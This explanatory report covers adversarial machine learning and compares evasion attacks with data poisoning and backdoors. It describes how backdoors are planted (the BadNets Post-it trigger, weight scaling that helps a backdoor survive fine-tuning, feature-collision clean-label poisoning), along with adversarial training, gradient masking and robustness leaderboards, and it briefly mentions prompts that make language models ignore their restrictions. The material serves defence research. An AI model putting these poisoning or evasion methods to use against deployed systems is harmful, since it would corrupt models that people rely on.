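# Adversarial training and backdoor defences: why evasion attacks have proved more tractable than poisoning

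## Evasion, poisoning and backdoors: what each attacker controls

Adversarial machine learning studies attacks on systems that learn from data and defences against those attacks. An evasion attack changes the input to a finished model so that the model gives a wrong or forbidden output. A poisoning attack tampers with the data a model learns from so that the resulting model is faulty. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, phrase or circumstance, called the trigger. Attackers usually plant backdoors by poisoning.

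The standard defence against evasion is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while training it and teach it the right answers on the attacked inputs. The protection is partial, but researchers can measure it. No defence against backdoors is as well established, which is the main reason for thinking evasion is the easier problem. Assessing this argument requires looking at what each attacker can change and what options that leaves the defender.

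### How a model learns, and how evasion uses the same machinery

Take a classifier that reads road signs from a car's camera. It is a function with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Pixels go in and a probability for each type of sign comes out; the most probable type is the answer. To set the weights, developers collect labelled photographs and pick a loss function, which gives a large number when the predictions are far from the labels and a small one when they are close. Training is a search for the weights θ that make the total loss as small as possible:

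minimise over θ: Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a photograph, yᵢ its label, F the model and L the loss. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so developers use gradient descent. A computer calculates the gradient, which shows how fast the loss would change if each weight changed a little. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

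An evasion attacker leaves the weights alone and turns the same calculation on the photograph. The gradient also gives the effect of each pixel on the loss, so the attacker can nudge the pixels of a stop sign in whatever direction makes the model more wrong:

maximise over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: L(F(x + δ; θ), y)

The altered photograph x + δ is an adversarial example. The limit ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, and the double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of the change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, a small ε means that no single pixel moves far. The ℓ2 norm takes the straight-line length of the whole change. With a small enough budget, a person sees an ordinary stop sign and the classifier reads a speed limit. (Adversarial training puts this maximisation inside the minimisation above, as a min-max problem.)

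Evasion attacks also work on physical objects. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a team that made a classifier misread real road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights either. Recent methods need only queries to the model, typically fewer than 1,000, and attackers can also develop an attack on a substitute model and then use it on the target.

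### Three ways to poison a road-sign classifier

Suppose someone slips mislabelled photographs into the training set more or less at random, with stop signs marked as warnings and warnings marked as speed limits. The weights that minimise the loss on that data work less well on real roads, and accuracy falls for all types of sign. This is availability poisoning, which *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) calls indiscriminate poisoning.

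In targeted poisoning, the attacker tries to change the model's output for specific inputs. For example, the attacker might choose the stop sign at one junction and add training photographs that push the model towards classifying that sign as "speed limit". The model classifies other signs as before, and nobody alters the sign itself. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) give the example of an attack that changes how a speech recognition system interprets a particular digit spoken by a particular person.

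The third kind is the backdoor, for which the road-sign experiment has actually been done. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used a dataset of 8,612 US traffic images with three classes of sign (stop, speed limit and warning). They copied some of the stop-sign images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on each sign, labelled the copies "speed limit", and trained a network on the dataset with these copies added. The network classified 89.3% of ordinary images correctly, against 90.0% for one trained on clean data. It classified 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

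The experiment used dirty labels: anyone who looked through the training set would find stop signs marked as speed limits. In clean-label poisoning every label is correct, either because the attacker has no control over labelling or because a reviewer might look. (Malware classifiers are a natural case, since outsiders can submit files but antivirus engines assign the labels.) It's less obvious how a correctly labelled photograph can do harm. One technique that Goldblum and colleagues explain is feature collision. Write f(x) for the network's internal representation of an image, the list of numbers from which its last layer picks a class. The attacker starts from an honest speed-limit photograph x_b, has a particular stop sign x_t in mind, and looks for the image x that minimises

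‖f(x) − f(x_t)‖² + β‖x − x_b‖²

The first term pulls the image towards the stop sign in the network's internal representation. The second keeps it looking like the original speed-limit sign, and β sets the balance between the two. A network that trains on enough such images learns to classify that neighbourhood, including the target stop sign, as "speed limit". Clean-label backdoors also exist, though according to Vassilev and colleagues they typically need more poisoned samples than dirty-label ones.

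### Data or weights, and what the defender is left with

An attacker who trains or supplies the model can edit the weights directly instead of poisoning the data. Gu and colleagues also did this, in a scenario where a user downloads the backdoored US network and retrains its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network classified 74.9% of clean images correctly and 61.6% of images with the trigger, so a weakened backdoor had survived. To strengthen it, they found the neurons in the US network that fired only when the trigger was present and multiplied the weights feeding those neurons by 20. After the same retraining, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered images and 68.3% on clean ones. This change required no new poisoned images, and a defender could not have detected it by inspecting the Swedish training images.

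Vassilev and colleagues distinguish direct tampering with a model, which they call "model poisoning", from data poisoning. The distinction matters because defenders differ in what they have access to. A developer defending against evasion usually has the training data, the training process and the weights, but not the future inputs. A developer who trains on photographs from the web has the same access, but some of the photographs may be poisoned. Cinà and colleagues describe two weaker positions. In fine-tuning, the user controls the last stage of training but takes the feature extractor from an untrusted source. In outsourced training, the user supplies the data, gets back either a finished model or only query access to it, and can do little more than check its accuracy on held-out images.

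Much of the work on backdoors assumes a defender with little to work with. In the scheme that Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023) present in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, a defender who arrives after training has a possibly backdoored model and perhaps a small set of clean data. The US intelligence research agency IARPA built its multi-year TrojAI programme around the same situation. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* that many organisations get their models from vendors and open repositories and know little or nothing about how the models were trained. So some of the apparent difficulty of defending against backdoors comes from studying them under conditions that are harsher for the defender.

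Researchers use a threat model to specify what the attacker can change, what the attacker knows and what counts as success. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test inputs. The attacker must poison the dataset and then add the trigger to a test input, for example by sticking a Post-it on a road sign.

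Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. A better attack can only lower that figure, so robust accuracy means very little without the attack and ε used to measure it. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack or trigger produces the behaviour the attacker wants. For the yellow-square network, clean accuracy was 89.3% and attack success rate 90.3%. A buyer who tested that network on ordinary photographs would have seen only the clean accuracy, because measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger.

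### A hard case: the perturbation that looks like a trigger

Universal perturbations make evasion harder to distinguish from backdoor attacks. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that adding a single small pattern to natural photographs makes an ordinary, unpoisoned image classifier get most of them wrong. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), patterns no larger than 4% of the image's norm changed the answer on roughly 80% of images or more. To an observer who sees only inputs and outputs, such a pattern behaves like a backdoor trigger, because one fixed pattern causes errors on many inputs.

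An attacker finds a universal perturbation by optimising against an existing model, but puts a backdoor in during training. Retraining the road-sign classifier on verified clean data means the Post-it no longer acts as a trigger. A universal perturbation would probably survive the retraining, since Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the same pattern transfers well between networks.

An evasion attacker is also limited to patterns the model is already weak to, while a backdoor attacker, as Gu and colleagues observe, can pick any trigger, including an inconspicuous one. In one of their controls, adding the yellow square to signs reduced a clean network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. With a backdoor that sends any marked sign to a random wrong class, accuracy fell to 1.3%. A defender with the weights can search for universal perturbations just as an attacker would, but only the person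 who planted a backdoor knows its trigger.

A defender who has only the finished model can't check how it was trained, so a planted backdoor is hard to tell apart from a weakness that arose in clean training. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) defines a natural backdoor as a weakness in a cleanly trained model that some fixed transformation of the input can exploit, and reports natural counterparts for most kinds of injected backdoor. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for natural backdoors in models that process computer code, across 44 combinations of model, task and target label. They found that natural triggers were common, though weaker than injected ones.

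Chen and colleagues argue that natural backdoors differ from universal perturbations because the triggers are features of the training data, such as variable names that happen to go with a label and that the model has learnt as shortcuts. They may well be right about the cause, but they find the triggers by minimising a loss over many inputs at once, much as a universal attack does, and nobody planted them. Under the definitions used here, a natural backdoor is therefore a weakness to evasion.

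Even with the vocabulary settled, a scanner that looks for suspiciously small and effective patterns can raise false alarms. *Universal Soldier* (2023) warns that, particularly on traffic-sign data, the natural features of a class may be strong enough to yield perturbations about as small as a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues report a related problem in TrojAI, where teams had to build filters against false alarms, many of which were ordinary classification errors.

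### What would make a threat tractable

In 2017, Gu and colleagues described adversarial inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models" and predicted that backdoors would remain a threat even after someone fixed those bugs, because neural networks are supposed to recognise properties of an input and treat them specially. In 2023, Wu and colleagues wrote that adversarial training is effective against adversarial examples but may be ineffective against backdoors planted through data. This report examines the broader claim that evasion attacks have proved more tractable than poisoning attacks.

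This comparison uses the following four conditions to clarify what "tractable" means. None of the works cited proposes them as a set.

1. The defender can specify the attacks, by writing down the set of changes that the attacker may make. "Any change to the pixels no larger than ε" is such a set.
2. The defender can generate them. Some procedure produces strong attacks from that set during development, so that the model can train on them.
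3. The defender can measure the defence, with a number that still means something when the attacker knows how the defence works.
4. Protection carries over to attacks that the defender did not train on.

Evasion within a small budget meets the first condition by definition, and gradients help considerably with the second. A defender who does not know a backdoor's trigger struggles to meet the first. But researchers chose the set of attacks in the first condition, and real attackers need not stay within it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which 100 of 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain were adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without optimising the changes. A crop can change nearly every pixel, which can put it outside a small budget.

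The same NIST taxonomy assesses the defences class by class, as of March 2025.

| Attack class | What the attacker controls | Assessment by Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Inputs at the time of use | Three approaches have proved resilient: adversarial training, randomised smoothing (taking the most likely answer under random noise) and formal verification (proofs about the network's output). All have costs in accuracy or computation; resisting evasion while keeping accuracy is an open problem |
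| Availability poisoning | Training data | Usually detectable from ordinary performance figures; data cleaning and robust training methods exist |
| Targeted poisoning | Training data, mostly without the labels | "Notoriously challenging"; an impossibility result covers attacks on whole subpopulations |
| Backdoor poisoning | Training data and inputs at the time of use | A vast literature, mostly on image classifiers with fixed triggers; strong defences still need research |
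| Model poisoning | Weights or training code | Determined attackers can bypass the filters used when many parties train a model jointly; the supply chain is a critical open problem |
| Direct prompting of language models | Prompts | Many proposals; current models remain highly vulnerable |

The table only partly supports the claim that evasion has proved more tractable than poisoning. Availability poisoning looks easier to catch than evasion, since a classifier that misreads ordinary signs fails an ordinary test. The claim is stronger for targeted poisoning and backdoors, which go undetected in the usual test because accuracy on clean data stays high. The last row weakens the claim, because a prompt that gets a language model to ignore its restrictions is also an evasion attack. Defences against such prompts have no record like the one in the first row, which rests largely on image classifiers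 and small perturbations. Even that record is hard to compare with the others, as Vassilev and colleagues complain that research on both evasion and poisoning lacks reliable benchmarks, making results from different papers routinely incomparable.

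## How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training examples as the developers collected them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed looking for weights that give a low average loss after an attacker has changed every example in the most damaging way the perturbation budget allows:

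minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(F(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ)

The inner maximisation is an evasion attack on one example, and the outer minimisation is training on the losses that these attacks produce.

Researchers had trained models on adversarial examples before 2017, but the min-max objective added a definition of success. If the largest loss around a photograph is small enough, no change within the budget can make the model misclassify it, including changes no attacker has thought of yet. This holds only for the true maximum, and training a large network has to rely on an estimate. Much of what goes wrong in adversarial training comes from bad estimates.

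### A worked example with two inputs

For a linear classifier, the inner maximisation can be solved exactly. For example, a classifier with two inputs and weights w = (2, −1) multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results, and outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. The margin is the sum multiplied by the correct label, so a positive margin means the classifier is correct. For the input (0.5, 0.2) with label +1, the margin is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8.

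Under the maximum norm (ℓ∞), the attacker may move each input by up to ε. The attacker does the most damage by lowering the first input, which counts towards the right answer, and raising the second, which counts against it. These changes reduce the margin by 2ε + ε = 3ε. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)).

| Budget ε | Worst input | Margin | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.371 |
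| 0.1 | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| 0.3 | (0.2, 0.5) | −0.1 | 0.744 |

With ε = 0.3 the margin is negative and the label flips. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) show in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that, in general, the worst margin is the ordinary margin minus ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of inputs, which they say is why tiny changes do so much harm. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. If their weights were as large on average as the ones above, changing each input by only 0.001 would shift the margin by about 4.6. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%.

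With logistic loss, gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the input. In the same example, an ordinary step therefore moves the weights in the direction (0.5, 0.2), and an adversarial step with ε = 0.1 moves them in the direction (0.4, 0.3). At a learning rate of 1, the adversarial step changes the weights to about (2.15, −0.89) and lowers the worst-case loss from 0.474 to 0.439, compared with 0.444 for the ordinary step. With ε = 0.3, the adversarial step moves the weights in the direction (0.2, 0.5) and mainly shrinks the second weight from −1 to −0.74, so the attacker gains less by raising the second input.

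### Projected gradient descent and one training update

In a deep network the gradient changes as the input moves, so there's no such formula for the worst input. Mądry and colleagues estimate that input with projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows for a photograph x with label y.

1. Start from a random point within the budget, by adding a random amount between −ε and ε to each pixel.
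2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at that point.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry of the gradient, and move every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the budget. Under the ℓ∞ norm this means that any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value goes back to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then return the altered photograph.

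On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, with seven steps of size 2. A pixel with brightness 120 can then end anywhere from 112 to 128. If it has reached 127 and the next gradient step raises it to 129, the projection returns it to 128.

Each training update starts with a batch of, say, 128 photographs. The training program runs PGD on each one with the weights frozen, then takes one ordinary gradient descent step on the weights, using the altered photographs with their original labels. The next update needs new attacks because the weights have changed.

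Adversarial training with seven PGD steps takes eight gradient calculations per update, while ordinary training takes one. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) attributes all of the extra computation to the inner search for adversarial examples.

Seven steps from one random start might not find an input close to the worst one, because the loss surface has many separate peaks and gradient methods can stop at any of them. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The peaks it reached were far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients won't find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist. This is good evidence for the networks they tested, and it's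 the main reason to treat a PGD-trained model as defended against attacks other than PGD.

Solving the min-max problem well can still produce a poor classifier, since the smallest achievable worst-case loss may be large. That loss depends partly on the size of the network, because the boundary between classes has to avoid a whole box around each example. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training had produced accurate classifiers of the same size.

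### Danskin's theorem, and where it stops applying

PGD looks for the worst input for the current weights. Once the weights change, a different input may be worst, so it isn't obvious that lowering the loss at the old one makes any progress on the maximum. The usual justification is a theorem that John Danskin published in 1967. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss on one example with weights θ and change δ, and φ(θ) for the largest value of g over all allowed δ. If g is smooth in θ and exactly one change δ* attains the maximum, then

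∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*)

The gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient at the worst input. The attacker's best δ may shift when the weights change, but near a maximum, a small shift in δ barely increases the loss. For a small enough step, almost all of the change in φ therefore comes from the change in the weights. In the two-input example, the best δ stays at (−0.1, +0.1) until one of the weights changes sign.

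Neural networks break the theorem's conditions in several ways. Many of their components have kinks, where the gradient is undefined. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on one, which seems fair. A more serious problem is that PGD finds a local peak, which may not be the highest. They reply that the peak is still the maximum within some smaller region, so the update lowers the worst loss there. This result is weaker than the one they wanted because it doesn't cover worse attacks elsewhere in the budget. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply when the inner problem is only approximately solved, and relies instead on the observation that the method works. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a case in which a suboptimal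 attack yields a gradient of zero, so training cannot proceed.

When two attacks tie for the worst loss, a training step based on only one of them can raise the worst-case loss, even though that attack is optimal. In an appendix, Mądry and colleagues derive a corollary that the gradient at any worst input, if it isn't zero, gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) published a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. The corollary's proof shows that moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, and then assumes that moving the opposite way must lower it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that attacks A and B tie for the worst loss in a model with two weights, and that the gradients of the loss with respect to those weights are (3, 1) under A and (−1, 1) under B. A developer who has found only A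 moves the weights in the direction (−3, −1). This lowers the loss under A but raises it under B, so the worst-case loss goes up. Moving in the direction (0, −1) would have lowered both.

Exact ties are presumably rare, but the restart experiment found many distant peaks of nearly equal height around the same image. So the evidence that PGD is a strong attack also suggests that near-ties are common. Latorre and colleagues propose a method that takes several worst inputs into account, and on CIFAR-10 it gained robustness faster early in training. But they report that plain PGD training does better on networks with the usual components, and that current theory can't explain why. Danskin's theorem is therefore best read as a motivation for the update. The direct evidence that the update works comes from the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in which the loss on PGD examples fell steadily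 throughout training.

### Why stale and weak attacks fail

Random noise within the budget takes the least computation to generate, but training on it hardly helps. Goodfellow and colleagues had a digit classifier with an error rate of 89.4% on adversarial examples. Similar networks trained with random noise of the same maximum size had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%. The effects of random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out, whereas an attacker chooses changes whose effects add up.

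Another option is to generate the attacks once, before training, and add them to the training set. The network learns to classify those particular images, but its weights change as it does so, and new weak directions appear. Cascade adversarial training used this approach, adding strong attacks generated on one model to the training data for a second model, which was also trained on fresh one-step attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, report that its accuracy under attack was 16%, compared with over 70% for PGD training at the same budget. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generating attacks in advance, because the fresh attacks were also weak.

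The one-step attack in question is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It calculates the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full budget:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(F(x; θ), y))

For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the worst input within the budget. For a deep network, it assumes that the gradient at the original photograph still points the right way at the edge of the budget, which may not be true. Training on FGSM examples cut the error rate of Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. When Mądry and colleagues trained a large network this way on CIFAR-10, it classified 95.1% of FGSM images correctly, compared with 90.3% of unaltered ones, but its accuracy under PGD was 0.0%. FGSM produces such a narrow set of images that the network can learn to recognise the alterations themselves, which reveal something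 about the label.

### Catastrophic overfitting

A network trained on one-step attacks can be fairly robust for many epochs (passes through the training data) and then, often suddenly, lose nearly all of its robustness to multi-step attacks. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. In robust overfitting, by contrast, robust accuracy on test images declines gradually, as *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) explains.

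Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch, while the network continued to resist the FGSM attack used in training. Pan then repeated the run with frequent checkpoints and measured the cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones). The cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed. By the end, the one-step attack no longer pointed in a useful direction, so the network was in effect training on clean images, and its accuracy on clean images rose.

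Training doesn't correct the collapse in robustness because the collapse barely changes the training loss, which leaves gradient descent with almost no gradient to reverse it. Pan evaluated networks along the straight line from a running average of recent weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along that line, while robustness fell by 69–77%.

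Developers of faster methods have tried many remedies for catastrophic overfitting, including random starting points, larger noise and step sizes that adapt during training (*SORA*, 2026). Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever robustness on held-out images drops by more than eight percentage points. The method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without resets and in none of four with them. With resets, it took about half as long as PGD training and reached similar robustness. Pan notes that, with only four runs, the true collapse rate with resets could be as high as 53%. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) still describes multi-step PGD as the de facto standard and catastrophic overfitting as a central obstacle to faster training.

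*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) links this failure to backdoors. It argues that the one-step perturbation acts as a trigger that the network overfits to, much as a poisoned network overfits to a yellow square. The network's higher accuracy on FGSM images than on clean ones fits this explanation well. The network learns the pattern in a similar way in both cases, but here nobody plants the trigger, and the developer has the procedure that generates it.

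### Gradient masking

After such a collapse, a network looks very robust when tested with weak attacks. Pan's collapsed network scored 86% against a three-step PGD attack with small steps, although the ten-step attack broke it. This is an example of gradient masking, in which the model still has adversarial examples within the budget but its gradients no longer lead an attacker to them. Masking makes a defence look good in tests without making it safer, because attackers can find those examples by other means.

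Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six completely and one partially while staying within the limits each defence had set for attackers. One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. This rounding has no usable gradient. The encoding's developers had built a special attack for such inputs, trained the network against it, and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues ran the network as normal but used a smooth approximation of the rounding to calculate gradients. Accuracy fell to 30% because the attack used in training had been too weak to prepare the network for this new attack. PGD training without the encoding achieves much higher accuracy.

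Attacks made on a different model had cut the thermometer network's accuracy to 67%, lower than the attack with full access had. This was a warning sign, because an attacker who knows the weights should never do worse than one who doesn't. Athalye and colleagues list similar signs: one-step attacks beat multi-step ones, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradients miss, a larger budget doesn't help the attacker, or an unlimited budget still leaves some images correctly classified. The digit classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues shows a hint of the same problem, as examples made on the undefended model gave an error rate of 19.6%, slightly above the 17.9% from direct attacks.

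Mądry and colleagues' PGD training was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its reported robustness. But training on a strong attack can still produce masking. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues found that their robust network had turned its first layer into a set of brightness thresholds. A pixel far enough below the threshold produces no output, even after a change of up to ε. This protects the network when every pixel can change only a little, but it also makes the gradient zero for those pixels, which misleads an attacker who can change a few pixels a lot. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) found that such networks mask their gradients against attacks measured in other norms. Networks trained on several norms at once did the same, so a low training loss against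 PGD is not proof of robustness. This also casts doubt on the considerable ℓ2 robustness that Mądry and colleagues reported for their MNIST network, since they measured it with PGD.

### TRADES

The best-known variant of PGD training lets the developer choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by splitting a model's error rate under attack, called robust error, into two parts. Clean error is the share of examples that the model misclassifies without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of a point where its answer changes.

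A toy problem shows that minimising clean error and minimising robust error can conflict. Inputs lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the correct label switches every ε along the line. A classifier that follows the labels perfectly has no clean error, but an attacker who can shift inputs by ε can move any of them past a switch, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, and no attack can increase its error. The example is extreme, because no sensible attack budget would be large enough to change the true label of every input.

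The method that Zhang and colleagues built on this analysis, TRADES, minimises the average of

L(F(x), y) + (1/λ) · max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(F(x), F(x + δ))

The left-hand term rewards correct answers on clean images. The right-hand term penalises any difference between the model's output on an image and its output on an attacked copy, whether or not the output is correct. The attack is PGD as before, except that it is aimed at increasing this difference. The gradient of the difference is zero at the clean image, so the search begins from a tiny random displacement. Because the right-hand term doesn't use the label, developers can also apply it to unlabelled images.

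A larger 1/λ puts more weight on robustness. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 across CIFAR-10 runs, clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%, and accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%. The only comparable setting in PGD training, as Mądry and colleagues defined it, is ε.

Masking can also occur with TRADES. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that robustness is overestimated in some runs on tasks with many classes, and advises against trusting the unmodified method as a baseline. Other variants add a second network. In *AdaGAT*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) train a smaller guide model alongside the main one and teach the main model to give the same output on attacked images as the guide gives on clean ones. They found that the main model became more robust when the guide's clean accuracy was somewhat lower,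 within a certain range. Such variants keep the inner attack but change the training objective in the outer step.

### Adversarial training and the four conditions

The perturbation budget meets the first condition for tractability, and PGD mostly meets the second by generating attacks within that budget. Developers have to check whether those attacks are strong, and stay strong as the weights change, by using better attacks than the ones they train on.

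The objective also defines what to measure, which is the model's performance on the worst allowed input, though in practice the result depends on the attack used in the test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) credit PGD and its successors with making it possible to generate strong attacks on image classifiers automatically and with little compute, but warn that tests against a fixed set of attacks still make defences look better than they are.

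Protection against attacks outside the set of perturbations used in training, the fourth condition, has to be tested empirically. The conjecture about gradient-based attackers covers only other ways of searching the same budget. A low value of the training objective does not limit the loss if an attacker uses a larger ε, measures changes in a different norm or rotates the photograph.

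## How much robustness image classifiers have gained

An undefended image classifier has almost no robust accuracy. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tested a standard network that correctly classified 94.78% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 0% of attacked ones. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255 brightness levels (8/255), the usual perturbation budget. Adversarial training has raised accuracy on attacked images from 0% to about 75%. Researchers can trust that figure more than most because they agreed on a common attack.

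### A common attack and a public leaderboard

When developers choose the attack that tests their own defence, a high score can mean a strong defence or a weak attack. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to the fixed settings, the automatic checks that each attack has converged, and the variety of methods:

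- Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
- Targeted Auto-PGD pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class, using a loss calculated from the differences between the model's raw class scores.
- Fast Adaptive Boundary looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class.
- Square Attack alters square blocks of pixels at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking is less of an obstacle.

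An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail. Salvatore and colleagues point out that the resulting score is still only an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) introduced *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. They report that re-testing with AutoAttack had lowered almost all the robustness figures in the original publications. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), that re-test covered more than 50 defences, and the published figures for many of them were more than ten points too high. RobustBench restricts models that use randomness or run an optimisation loop while classifying, because its creators consider such defences prone to gradient masking.

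How much robustness a classifier appears to gain can depend greatly on the attack used to test it. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added a new module to a small adversarially trained network. Accuracy rose from 49.1% to 58.7% under 20-step PGD, but only from 44.3% to 47.3% under AutoAttack. The paper also tested two modules from 2021, CAS and CIFS. Both raised accuracy under PGD but slightly lowered it under AutoAttack, so testing with PGD alone would have made a small loss look like a gain.

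AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) cites earlier examples of this and describes models with masked gradients that kept 80–90% accuracy under standard PGD, although an attacker could break them completely. The maintainers of RobustBench therefore invite adaptive attacks on the listed models. For small pixel changes, this arrangement comes close to meeting the third condition for tractability, a measurement that remains meaningful against an informed attacker.

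### The scores on CIFAR-10

The table shows robust accuracy over time at ε = 8/255 under the maximum norm. The result for the method that Mądry and colleagues presented at a 2018 conference comes from Gonçalves and colleagues, who reran it on a small network. The 2019 model is an example in RobustBench's instructions. The last two records come from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) and *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024).

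| Date | Main change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 method, rerun in 2026 | PGD training of a small network | 85.0% | 44.3% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled images | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| October 2020 | Larger network, extra images | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | Synthetic images, modified network | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| April 2024 | More and better synthetic images, larger network | 93.7% | 73.7% |
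| June 2024 | Filter added after training | 93.6% | 75.3% |

The result in the last row required no new training. Amini and colleagues took the previous record holder, recorded the average value of each internal channel over the training set, and inserted a filter that replaces any value near the average with the average. They argue that these small variations carry little information about the class but that an attacker can exploit them. The filter's gradient is zero for the values it replaces, which made it hard to train with. Zero gradients also misled attackers in the masked defences of 2018, so the final 1.6 points seem less certain than the rest, though Square Attack partly guards against this error.

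That entry was still at the top in July 2026, when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench rankings with ordinary classifiers. The newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. Two chart captions in *VanillaBench* give the range of robust accuracy as 27–64% for CIFAR-10 and 26–64% for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The captions are almost certainly wrong, because the paper's text puts the top entries at 75.28% and 62.12%, and Amini and colleagues report the same two scores.

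The top model on CIFAR-10 classifies 93.6% of images correctly without an attack and 75.3% with one. An attacker with this budget can therefore still make the model misclassify about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right.

### The scores on ImageNet

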